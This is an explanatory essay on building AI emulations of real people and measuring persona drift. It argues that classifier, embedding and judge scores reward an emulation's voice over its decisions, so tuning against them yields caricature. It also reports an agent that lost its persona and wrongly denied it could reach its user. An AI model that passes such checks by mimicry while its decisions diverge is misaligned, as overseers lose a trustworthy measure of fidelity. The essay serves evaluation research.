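# How to tune an AI emulation of a person when consistency scores reward mimicry

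## Emulations of people, drift and the scores used to detect it

An emulation of a person is a language model set up to answer and decide as a particular real person, the original, would. Market researchers build emulations of survey respondents, which they usually call "digital twins", and some people working on AI safety want emulations of particular researchers. An emulation can lose the original's voice, which anyone who knows the original will notice within a few lines. It can also keep the voice but make different choices from the original, which is harder to notice. The simple scores that builders use to check an emulation mostly measure voice.

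The simplest way to build an emulation is to write a prompt. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes a model given a standing instruction to think and react as one specific person, followed by that participant's survey answers, both summarised and raw. The instruction told the model to treat the answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Copying the script would be mimicry, which means reproducing a person's wording, tone and habits without reproducing their decisions.

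If the original has written more than fits comfortably into a prompt, the builder can keep the writings in a searchable store and retrieve the passages relevant to each question. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on those writings, which builds the person's patterns into the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Builders can combine these methods, and each has its own settings, so they need a numerical score to choose among the options. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which emulated 500 participants in a German household survey, compared 60 combinations of model, prompt format, reasoning mode and amount of personal information, and found no earlier systematic comparison of such choices.

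The case for emulating a researcher is that good judgment is scarce and a model is easy to copy. A forum post, *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, proposes collecting everything the person has written, fine-tuning the strongest available model on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) Another post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, makes the same argument about MIRI's co-founder. One commenter, who often asks models to criticise drafts in Yudkowsky's manner, objected that the answers lack the unusual insight that makes the real person worth asking.

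That objection matters more now that AI agents can do a good deal of research labour without emulating anybody. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, such agents closed 85% of a gap in deception safety, while human researchers closed 20%. An emulation would add one person's sense of which experiment is worth funding or which result looks wrong, applied to problems that person never worked on, where there is no written answer to copy. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this situation, using the work of 217 AI researchers. The models were given each researcher's papers on earlier topics and asked for that researcher's approach to a problem from their most recent topic, where old phrases and favourite methods should help less.

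### Drift

Drift is the gradual movement of an emulation's behaviour away from the original person's over a session. Most measurements of drift use invented characters or a model's default manner. They are good evidence that personas drift, but much weaker evidence of how far an emulated researcher's decisions would drift.

In an extreme case from February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could reach its user on the chat service Discord, where the two were talking. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the software around the model, which supplied the persona text when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed, even though the conversation history remained. At least one failure occurred in 37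 of 40 sessions when Fraile Navarro reproduced the omission, and in none of 20 sessions when the persona text was present at every turn.

In the original incident the user objected, and Paul seemed to come back. Fraile Navarro checked whether such recoveries were real by asking 18 recovered agents who was speaking. Only one still answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude, the underlying assistant, though their conversation had looked normal until then.

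The Paul failure could follow a single automated check-in, but Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured a slower drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. After every four turns, four model judges rated the latest stretch on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, so by the end the simulated students showed little of the ADHD that defined their personas.

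Much of this movement is a return to the model's default behaviour. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models playing fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models' answers on a personality test moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same model gave with no character assigned. Ratings of how well the models played the part fell faster when users brought tasks than when users interviewed the character about itself, which is a problem for an emulated researcher because it is used entirely for tasks.

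Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift using a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. They recorded activations while the model behaved normally and while it played a few hundred roles. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default persona as a helpful assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns, help with coding and writing kept models near the default, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Some apparently gradual drift may therefore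 be a reaction to the user's latest message.

A model's style can also shift toward that of its conversation partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on controversial topics. Across topics, each model's final replies settled into a region of their own, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. When two different models debated, they influenced each other's style unequally. Claude Haiku had a large effect on its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The styles of two emulated researchers in discussion could presumably blend in the same way.

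Drift doesn't have to build up steadily, either. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on snapshots from a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen had clearly left their usual assistant manner, often at the earliest snapshot. A builder who expects slow decay and checks only late in a session could miss when the drift began.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is any technique meant to keep an emulation faithful to the original during extended use. There are five main techniques:

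- Retrieving writings: before each answer, the system looks up what the original wrote on related matters and adds it to the prompt.
- Re-inserting persona material: the system repeats the description of the original, or a short reminder of it, at intervals during the session.
- Steering internal activations: the system adjusts the model's activations while it generates text, as Lu and colleagues did by setting a floor under the model's position on the Assistant Axis.
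- Consulting the person at intervals: the original answers some of the live questions, and the builder corrects the emulation accordingly.
- Pooling several runs: the system puts the same question to several separate sessions and takes the majority or average answer, so that one stray session counts for less.

The evidence for these is uneven. Lu and colleagues' floor cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without hurting the models' abilities, but it holds a model to its default assistant persona. An emulation has to stay away from that default, so it would need its own direction. The support for consultation is mainly theoretical. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on emulation as a route to safe AI, argues that a copy made once would drift from its original unless it kept studying that person. Pooling runs does not correct an error that they all share.

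Researchers have measured the effects of re-insertion directly. Leins and colleagues found that repeating the full persona slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Ding and colleagues found that one short inserted exchange mostly restored the assistant manner, but their placebo controls suggest that it worked largely as a generic reset of tone. An anchor can therefore improve measured style even if its content has little effect.

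### Two replies to one question

Builders usually test whether an anchor works with a consistency score, which is any automatic or human rating of how in-character an output is, made without knowing what the original would decide. The automatic scores fall into three families. An in-character classifier is a model trained to tell the original's text from other people's. Embedding similarity converts two texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how close the vectors are. A model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a model judge to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on freedom from slips such as mentioning being a language model, but none of these three ratings assesses choices.

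Such scores have practical advantages. They cost little to collect. Leins and colleagues obtained 604,800 item ratings from their judges, which no panel of people would have supplied. The scores are also available immediately, so a system can correct an emulation between turns, and they can be used when the person being emulated is busy, unwilling or dead.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a researcher reviews proposals for a small fund. She writes short, blunt sentences, often opens with a question, and tends to favor cheap experiments. She also rejects every experiment whose result would look the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. A proposal with that flaw arrives, and a colleague asks two emulations of her, "Should we fund this experiment?"

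One reply reads: "What do we lose if it flops? Two weeks and some compute. It's ugly, it's cheap, and I like ugly and cheap. Fund it." The other reads: "I recommend against funding this experiment. Both hypotheses predict the same result, so running it would not tell them apart." The first reply sounds like her but gets the decision wrong. The second gives her decision and her reason, in flat prose that anyone could have written.

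A classifier would almost certainly score the blunt reply higher, since the opening question and clipped rhythm are what distinguish her text from other people's. Embedding similarity would probably separate the two less, because both concern the same proposal. The blunt reply might score slightly higher for its familiar phrasing, and the verdict would count for little. A model judge's choice would depend heavily on its instructions. It would probably pick the blunt reply if asked which one sounds more like her. If it had her past reviews and were told to compare the reasoning, it might pick the flat one, but it would be guessing at her decision, and someone would have to check how often it guesses right.

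Results from real models give some reason to distinguish an emulation's voice from its choices. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told models to act as overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investors, then had them buy, hold or sell one stock on each of 102 trading days. They scored only what the models did, not what they wrote. The personas changed the trading, but some that looked stable had collapsed into favouring one kind of action with little regard to the market. Because the personas were investor types and not real people, the experiment cannot show how often an emulation would choose differently from the person it emulates. It does show that a persona can visibly affect behaviour and remain stable without reproducing anyone's judgment.

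For a single question the damage is limited, because the colleague can read "Fund it" and argue. The damage grows when a builder tries fifty settings of an anchor and keeps whichever scores highest. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Before any tuning, a high score may be a fair sign of a good emulation, since giving a model more of the original's material could improve both voice and judgment. But picking the highest-scoring setting favours whatever raises the score most easily, and phrasing is usually easier to copy than judgment.

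The best result in the experiment by Leins and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. In one condition, a separate model received a list of the symptoms that had faded or grown since the first rating and wrote the simulated student a short instruction to correct them. This slowed the decline by 87%. But the experiment measured success with the same symptom ratings, so the figure would be similar whether the whole persona had held steady or the agent had only displayed the listed symptoms when told to. Displaying the symptoms may be good enough for a simulated student, but an emulated reviewer could pass the equivalent test by asking more blunt questions, even if it had drifted from the person in other ways.

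A commenter on *Project “MIRI as a Service”* suggested another test: ask the emulation and the researcher the same questions, compare their answers, and have the researcher rate the emulation. This takes the researcher's time, and the shortage of that time was the reason for building an emulation.

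## Establishing what the person would decide

A builder can check an emulation by asking it and the original person the same questions. This assumes that the person has one answer to each question, but people often have several. The fund reviewer might approve a proposal on first reading, reject it after a weekend's thought, and learn two years later that the experiment would have settled an important dispute. An emulation that aims at one of these answers will sometimes miss the others, so the builder has to choose which one to aim at before collecting data.

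### Which decision counts

The easiest target to measure is what the original would choose immediately, because a willing person can get through dozens of cases in an hour. This target suits an emulation that will sort many proposals quickly. But the answers are noisy and depend on things like tiredness and the order of the cases.

For an emulated researcher, the choice the original would make after reflection is usually a better target than her first reaction, because people consult researchers for their considered judgment. But reflection has no natural end. With another month and a conversation with the right expert, a researcher reviewing proposals might reverse many of her verdicts. A builder can deal with this by fixing the conditions for reflection, for example an hour per proposal with access to the literature but not to colleagues, and giving the emulation the same documents.

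Predicting the best choice is different from predicting the person's choice, because the person can be wrong. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, a model learns to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark, and public leaderboards supply the correct answers. Someone who has results like these can train on them directly, without emulating anybody. An emulation is more useful when such results don't exist yet, but then nobody can check whether the person was right.

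An emulation can be faithful to a person and still be wrong. Suppose a grant reviewer rejects a proposal because she distrusts small samples, but another funder pays for the experiment and larger studies confirm the result. An emulation of her should still reject the proposal, because approving it would be right but would not match her decision.

There are plenty of real examples of emulations that answer correctly but not as the person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built emulations of 2,058 Americans from their answers to a long survey, then gave the emulations tasks that the people had also done. One task offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that killed 10% of the people it infected. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the emulations did. In a guessing task where the best strategy is to pick the likelier outcome every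 time, all the emulations did so, compared with only about 30% of the people. Asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the emulations correctly answered 54.

Newer models still have this problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the tasks with six of them, and all six played the guessing task optimally. An emulated researcher might likewise spot a statistical error that the original would have missed. Colleagues may welcome the correction, but it counts as a miss on a test of faithfulness. A builder who scores it as a hit will mistake a stronger underlying model for a more faithful emulation.

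### Building a decision set

A decision set is a collection of cases with the original's recorded choices, which the builder keeps out of the emulation's material. For a researcher, the obvious sources are old referee reports, grant scores, funding decisions, and choices about which experiments to run or abandon. These decisions had real consequences, which is an advantage over hypothetical questions. But the surviving record contains many projects that the researcher pursued and few that she briefly considered and dropped. Some of the decisions recorded as hers were also really made by a committee.

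The builder has to reconstruct each case as it stood before the decision. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 152 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. A language model extracted the problem, the gap in earlier work, the motivation and the method from each paper, and human annotators checked its output. The reference answers are the decisions of each paper's team, but the same procedure would work for one person's papers. Its weakness is that a published paper is a tidied account, and the researcher may have thought of the motivation in the introduction after seeing the results.

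Sealed answers avoid that weakness. The original decides a batch of new cases, and someone stores the answers before anybody runs the emulation on them. This takes the original's time, but a few dozen sealed cases are probably worth more than several hundred old ones of doubtful origin. For each case, old or new, the record should include:

- the documents that the original had at the time, without any later material that gives away the outcome;
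- the available options, including the ones that the original turned down;
- the choice, its date, and the original's confidence in it;
- the main reason, and what would have changed the original's mind.

Reasons matter because two reviewers can reject the same proposal on different grounds and then disagree about the next one. An emulation that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason has probably been lucky. To score reasons, a builder can borrow another step from Si and colleagues, who turned each reference answer into a checklist and had a model mark each item as present, partly present or absent. On 20 examples, the checklist scores for research ideas correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 for the best model judge without a checklist. The checklists also showed where an AI agent's ideas differed from the reference answers. Its best idea for each paper fully matched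 42% of the items about the research problem, but only 12% of those about the method.

The person's reasons need the same protection as their choices. In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models predict the decisions of characters in novels. GPT-4 got 62.92% right, and 95.46% when the prompt included the character's motive. Part of that jump may be legitimate, since a motive narrows down a choice. But the motives came from analyses by people who had read the whole book, so some must have given the answer away. A review whose first paragraph explains what worried the reviewer would give away the reviewer's decision in the same way.

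#### Splitting the material and checking for leaks

If the builder divides the original's writings at random, the emulation may get a review of one version of a proposal and then be tested on the next version. Splitting by date prevents most of this. The emulation gets everything written before a cut-off, and the test uses decisions made after it. Holding out whole topics as well, as Gu and colleagues did, makes old verdicts harder to reuse. But people change their minds, so with a split by date, the emulation may get a recent decision wrong because it accurately reproduces the researcher's views from three years ago.

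Leakage from the model's own training data is harder to rule out, because the builder usually can't inspect that data. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely case from a test of the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The emulations showed the effect strongly in a famous published version of the experiment but not in an unpublished one. They had presumably picked up the famous result in training, so reproducing it was no evidence that they could predict people.

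One precaution is to test on events from after the model's training data ends. Si and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason, even though stronger models were available by the time they published. Any builder who wants to use the newest model faces the same trade-off, because it has the fewest past decisions made after its training data ends. Sealed answers avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues used a cruder precaution, excluding non-fiction and very popular books.

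Some checks take little enough effort to run every time. The builder can search the emulation's files for names and distinctive phrases from each test case, since a blog post may mention a decision that seems private from the formal record. The builder can also give the bare model the original's name and ask what the original decided. It is also a warning sign if the emulation does much better on old public cases than on sealed ones, though the old cases might just be easier.

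#### When the original can't answer

If the person is dead or unwilling to take part, the builder has to work from records. Unpublished letters and reviews are the most valuable, because a famous person's public decisions are very likely in the training data of every current model. The person can't decide a case again on request, but the records may include one they happened to decide twice, such as a proposal resubmitted almost unchanged a year later. Former colleagues can guess at missing answers, but the builder should report those cases separately because they measure agreement with the colleagues' picture of the person.

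### Floor and ceiling

Decision agreement is the share of held-out cases in which the emulation chooses what the person chose. The figure means little on its own. If a fund's reviewer turns down 70% of proposals, a program that rejects everything agrees with her 70% of the time. She might also agree with her own earlier verdicts only 80% of the time, in which case an emulation shouldn't be expected to reach 95%.

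The retest ceiling is how often the original person repeats their own choice when asked again. Toubia and colleagues measured it in a four-round survey that took participants an average of 2.42 hours. They held back 88 questions, grouped into 17 tasks, and built the emulations from the other answers. In the last round, they repeated the held-back questions under the same experimental conditions, roughly two to four weeks after participants had first answered them. For yes/no questions, accuracy was whether two answers matched. For numerical questions, it was one minus the distance between the answers, as a fraction of the possible range. Measured against participants' first answers, their repeat answers scored 81.72%, the emulations scored 71.72%, and random guessing scored 59.17%.

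Toubia and colleagues also divided the emulations' score by the people's score, which is the ceiling, and got 88%, but random guessing gets 72% by the same calculation. This ratio overstates how good every emulation is, because it counts agreement that requires no knowledge of anyone.

An emulation can also score above the ceiling. Suppose the reviewer would reject a borderline proposal nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but an emulation that always rejects it will match her 90% of the time. The ceiling is best read as the score at which an emulation predicts the original's next answer as well as the original's last answer does. Asking again too soon raises the ceiling, because people remember what they said, and waiting too long lowers it, because they learn things in between.

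The floor that matters most is the generic baseline, the decision agreement of the same model with no information about the original, or only demographic information. It shows how much of the agreement comes from the model's general sense of what people choose. Toubia and colleagues did not measure one, but Peng, Brucks and colleagues did. They invited people from the same panel to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They then put the same questions to GPT-4.1 with four amounts of information, down to none and no model at all:

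| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation with the full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Same model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Same model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

More than 500 survey answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, a difference well within chance.

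The accuracy figures are high because most answers to most questions are close together. On a 7-point scale, an answer of 4 can never be more than 3 points off, so it always scores at least 0.5, and much more if people cluster near the middle. A model that gives every person a sensible average answer will therefore look accurate without distinguishing one person from another. The emulations tended toward such average answers. Their answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they emulated.

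Correlation, which here measures whether the emulations put people in the right order, did improve with more information. Peng, Brucks and colleagues explain how this can happen without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics alone might give 3 for both, and the full survey might give 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the order is now right. Getting the order right would help a marketer who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy, but it is less useful to someone who wants one researcher's verdict on one proposal.

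The published version of Peng, Gui and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, appeared in *Science Advances* in September 2026 and keeps the preprint's main averages. It applies a stricter statistical test, which reduces the number of outcomes with a clearly positive correlation from 128 to 97. It also makes clear that the researchers preregistered the 19 studies and the use of correlation, meaning they committed to them in writing beforehand, but did not preregister the accuracy measure or the comparison with generic personas. The best-known result therefore comes from exploratory analysis, though it is still hard to dismiss because the difference was almost zero across 164 outcomes.

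Later models have barely changed the accuracy figures. On the original 17 tasks, the six models that Zhang and Ma tested scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most were open-weight models and none was among the strongest available in 2026, so a frontier model might do better. Zhang and Ma also found that correlations across one person's answers were much higher than correlations across people on one question. Someone emulating a single researcher can compute only the first kind, which can be high merely because some proposals are better than others.

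### Person-specific gain

Person-specific gain combines the floor and the ceiling in one number, the part of the distance between them that the emulation covers:

person-specific gain = (emulation − generic) / (retest − generic)

Suppose an emulation of the fund reviewer agrees with her on 72% of held-out proposals. The same model agrees with her on 68% when given only her field and seniority, and she repeats her own verdicts 82% of the time. The gain is (0.72 − 0.68) / (0.82 − 0.68) = 0.29, so the emulation has captured less than a third of what there was to learn about this reviewer in particular. A seller could instead divide 0.72 by 0.82 and truthfully advertise 88%.

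A gain of zero means the personal material made no difference, and a negative gain means it did harm. The gain can exceed 1 because an emulation can beat the retest ceiling. The gain becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together, which happens when nearly all the proposals are obviously good or obviously bad. Even with the 100 proposals in the invented case, one extra match would move the gain by 0.07, so a small decision set can't distinguish between two similar settings.

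The choice of floor also makes a large difference. The full emulations' gain is about 0.03 when measured from the demographics-only baseline and about 0.17 when measured from the model with no personal information. These are rough estimates because Peng, Brucks and colleagues did not retest their new questions, so the estimates use the earlier retest figure of 0.817, which came from the same panel but different questions. For an emulated researcher, the fair floor is a model that knows the person's field and seniority, since a colleague could get a generic expert's opinion without an emulation.

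An emulation may also do well on typical people but badly on unusual ones, and averages can hide this. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. For openness, Gemma's average error on a 1-to-5 scale was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error with the posts was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open. These models are old or small, so the study is a better guide to reading averages than to current models' abilities.

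A researcher worth emulating is probably unusual in some of their judgments, and those are the judgments that a generic model will miss. The decision set should therefore contain plenty of cases on which competent researchers disagree. It is better to find these cases by asking a few of the researcher's peers to decide them than by keeping the ones that the generic model gets wrong. Keeping only those would make the generic model's baseline score zero by construction, so even an emulation that answered at random would appear to have captured something personal.

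A low gain can come from the data rather than the model. In the preprint, Peng, Gui and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same survey answers, together with other people's responses to each new question. Even with data from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the held-out responses stayed below 0.29. The survey answers apparently contained little information about how the same people would answer unrelated questions, at least in a form that either method could use. Twenty years of a researcher's reviews may contain far more information about the next review, but that is an untested guess.

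### Benchmarks from life histories

Some benchmarks test decisions with invented people, which avoids privacy problems and lets researchers control what the model sees. LIFECHOICE, an early example by Xu and colleagues, contains 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. In one question, the model must predict whether Jean Valjean, living safely under a new name, will give himself up to save a man the court has mistaken for him. The best system chose correctly 67.95% of the time and human readers 92.01%, but the readers had the novel's text, while the models had a condensed profile of the character. With the same profile, readers scored 74.78%, so most of the gap came from what the profile left out. Novelists also arrange choices to follow from earlier events, whereas a researcher's real decisions sometimes depend on a deadline or a co-author.

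Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote the characters in *HEART-Bench* from scratch, giving each of the 11 characters 1,000 memories. Models answered 673 multiple-choice questions about how one of the characters would respond to a situation. The wrong options were other characters' responses to the same situation. Without the memories, models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they could not infer the answers from the questions alone. With the memories, the best model scored 64.9%. On 150 of the questions, four psychology students with the same information averaged 80.8%, while that model scored 64.0%.

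One of their controls would also work well with real people. When they gave the models memories from the wrong character, average accuracy on a subset of the questions fell from 42.6% to 23.5%. A builder can run the same test by loading an emulation with another researcher's files. If it still agrees with the original person almost as often, it was making little use of that person's files.

*HEART-Bench* has a weakness as a test of decisions, though, because a model could get at least one question right by matching the character's manner. In that question, all four options have the character file the same complaint, and the correct one has the careful preparation, solitary approach and concise wording that suit a reserved person. The answer key is also a matter of opinion, because language models drafted the responses and experts then selected and edited the ones that seemed most in character.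 Nobody made these choices in real life, so there is no retest ceiling, and the students' 80.8% measures how well readers can recover the experts' view. Peng, Zhang and colleagues don't intend the benchmark for predicting real individuals, and they list answers based on observed human behaviour as one future improvement.

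## What classifiers and embedding similarity measure

An in-character classifier can score an exaggerated imitation of a person above the person's own writing. Embedding similarity can stay almost the same when a reply changes from "fund it" to "don't fund it".

### What an in-character classifier learns

An in-character classifier for the fund reviewer might be trained on 500 of her memos and 500 by reviewers at similar funds. Given a new memo, the classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that she wrote it.

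With equal numbers of texts on each side, a perfectly trained classifier would output

p(text | original) / [p(text | original) + p(text | others)]

where p(text | original) is the probability that the original would write this text, and p(text | others) is the probability that someone else would. Dividing the top and bottom by p(text | others) turns this into r / (r + 1), where r is the likelihood ratio:

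r = p(text | original) / p(text | others)

The output rises with r and depends on nothing else. (If the builder trains on more of one kind of text than the other, the outputs shift but the ranking of texts stays the same.)

A phrase can have a high ratio because the original uses it often or because other people hardly ever do. Only rare use by other people can make the ratio very high, because the original can use a phrase in at most 100% of her memos, while other people's use can be close to zero. So the highest-scoring text is the one least like other people's writing that she might conceivably have written, and it may be quite untypical of her.

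Suppose the phrase "What do we lose if it flops?" appears in 5% of her memos and 0.05% of other reviewers' memos, a ratio of 100. A classifier that used only this phrase would give a memo containing it a score of 100/101, or 0.99. A memo without it would have a ratio of 0.95/0.9995 and score 0.49. The small penalty for leaving the phrase out is reasonable, because 95% of her real memos don't contain it. But a builder who tunes the emulation for the highest score will get the phrase in every memo, 20 times as often as she uses it.

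More phrases make this worse. If she has three such phrases and uses them independently, a memo with all three has a ratio of one million, but only about one in 8,000 of her memos would have all three.

A verdict changes the score much less than a catchphrase does. Suppose she rejects 70% of proposals and other reviewers reject 60%. The ratio is then 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, for a rejection and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for an approval. If an emulation wrongly changes a rejection to an approval, the memo's ratio falls by about a third. If it also adds the catchphrase, the ratio is about 68 times that of the correct memo.

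That calculation uses only how often she rejects proposals in general. Most classifiers process the reply without the question, so they can't assess whether this particular proposal deserved rejection. If a builder trains the classifier on the proposal and the memo together, it could in principle learn how she responds to a given kind of proposal. I expect this to work poorly because her voice identifies her in almost every memo, so learning her judgment would add little to the classifier's accuracy.

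The choice of "others" also affects what the classifier measures. If the comparison texts come from novices, the classifier partly learns to detect expertise, and if they come from another field, it learns to detect the topic. If they are ordinary chatbot output, an emulation can score well merely by not sounding like a chatbot. The best comparison texts come from peers writing about the same proposals. Even then, an emulation may produce text unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and the classifier's output may then have little to do with the ratio.

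A simple way to detect exaggeration is to score the original person's own memos that the classifier did not see in training. An emulation that scores far above them is overdoing something. In the example, her real memos would average 0.51, while the emulation that always uses the catchphrase would score 0.99.

### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature in simulated members of social groups. It defines a caricature as an imitation that individuates its subject, meaning that readers can tell who it is, and exaggerates the features that make the subject recognizable. An in-character classifier tests for individuation but not for exaggeration.

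In one study, GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as a conservative or a nonbinary person. A classifier then had to separate each persona's text from text by an unspecified "person". Its average accuracy on the interviews was above 0.95 for every persona, so accuracy could not show which personas were caricatures.

To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues built a scale from topic to persona. They used log-odds ratios to find the words that distinguished each end, then defined the two ends with embeddings of sentences containing those words. A comment near the persona end was mostly about being that kind of person. For example, GPT-4's nonbinary person wrote about identity when given the topic of computers and electronics. In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores.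 Broad topics such as health also produced more exaggeration than specific questions.

These results come from group personas and an old model, so they don't show how badly an emulation of one researcher would exaggerate. They do suggest testing the emulation on both specific proposals and broad questions about its field, since the broad questions may bring out more of its stock phrases.

Later work found exaggeration in what personas choose as well as in how they write. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from respondents' answers to a US election survey and asked each persona to rate its own party and the opposing party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 15 points larger for the personas than for the respondents. Removing the lines about what each persona loved and hated brought the gap down to the survey's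 value.

Other answers stayed extreme after that change. With the full description, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. These judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures they checked, including how often people on Twitter follow members of the other party.

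Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be salience. A survey records where people stand on an issue but often not how much they care about it, and a persona prompt turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. An emulation of a researcher could go wrong in the same way. If her description includes "distrusts small samples", the emulation may object to the sample size in every review, even when she would have let it pass. Some of its verdicts would then be wrong, but a classifier might still give it a higher score because the objection is typical of her.

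The emulations built from long surveys made the opposite error and were too generic. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that their answers were closer to those of emulations given only demographic facts than to those of the people themselves. Both findings could hold for the same emulation if models exaggerate the few traits a prompt states outright and give generic answers about everything else, though this is a guess. That would be bad for an emulated researcher, who would have obvious mannerisms but ordinary judgment.

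### Classifier scores in simulated meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used classifiers to score emulations of real officials. They collected public recordings of a Washington, DC appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council, and identified who was speaking. They had three open-weight models play the participants in simulated meetings, with and without fine-tuning on transcripts of the recordings.

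The first score, the classifier fool rate, uses a separate classifier for each speaker, trained on that person's turns and an equal number of randomly chosen turns by other people. The fool rate is the share of an emulation's turns that this classifier assigns to the real speaker. The second score, speaker attribution accuracy, uses one classifier that picks the speaker from everyone in the dataset. A bland remark that any board member might make can pass the first test but will often fail the second, which favors turns that only one person would plausibly have produced.

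Fine-tuning raised both scores for all three models. Merrill and Srivastava also checked whether each simulated speaker's votes fitted what that speaker had said earlier in the meeting. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on this measure. The table gives the results for models whose transcripts included action tags, labels such as "propose motion" at the start of each turn.

| Model | Fool rate, prompt only | Fool rate, fine-tuned | Votes fit earlier remarks, prompt only | Votes fit earlier remarks, fine-tuned |
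|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.889 | 0.701 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.925 | 0.740 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.667 | 0.589 |

In these runs, the emulations became more recognisable while their votes became less consistent with their remarks. Without the tags, consistency rose for two models and fell slightly for the third. The margins of error are wide throughout. The vote measure is weaker than decision agreement because it compares a simulated vote with simulated remarks, not with the real official's vote. Still, a builder looking only at the fool rate would have seen steady improvement in every case.

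The prompt also had a large effect on the scores. With the full prompt, the fine-tuned models that used tags had an average fool rate of 0.64. The rate rose to 0.89 when Merrill and Srivastava removed a numerical summary of each speaker's habits, such as how often the person asked questions. The classifiers assigned an average of about 87% of the speakers' real held-out turns to the right person, so the best setting was already about as convincing to the classifiers as the real speakers. A higher score would have meant that the imitations were more recognisable than the speakers' own turns. The comparison of prompts did not include the votes, so it can't show whether the shorter prompt made the decisions better or worse.

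The scores behaved oddly over the course of a meeting. Merrill and Srivastava compared the first and last tenths of each simulation, expecting that the emulations might fade into generic dialogue. Later turns by the fine-tuned models were often easier to attribute to the right speaker than earlier ones. The average fool rate rose in all six fine-tuned settings, by between 0.02 and 0.14, while attribution accuracy rose in three and fell in three. (One figure caption defines the change in the opposite direction, which would turn the rises into falls, but the text consistently describes rises.)

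Their explanation is that the models had learned to continue an existing dialogue. The first turns of a simulation have almost no dialogue before them, so they look less like the training examples than later turns do. Another possibility is that each emulation repeated its own earlier phrases from the transcript. Either way, someone using the classifier to watch for drift could see the score improve during a session without learning whether the emulation's decisions had stayed the same.

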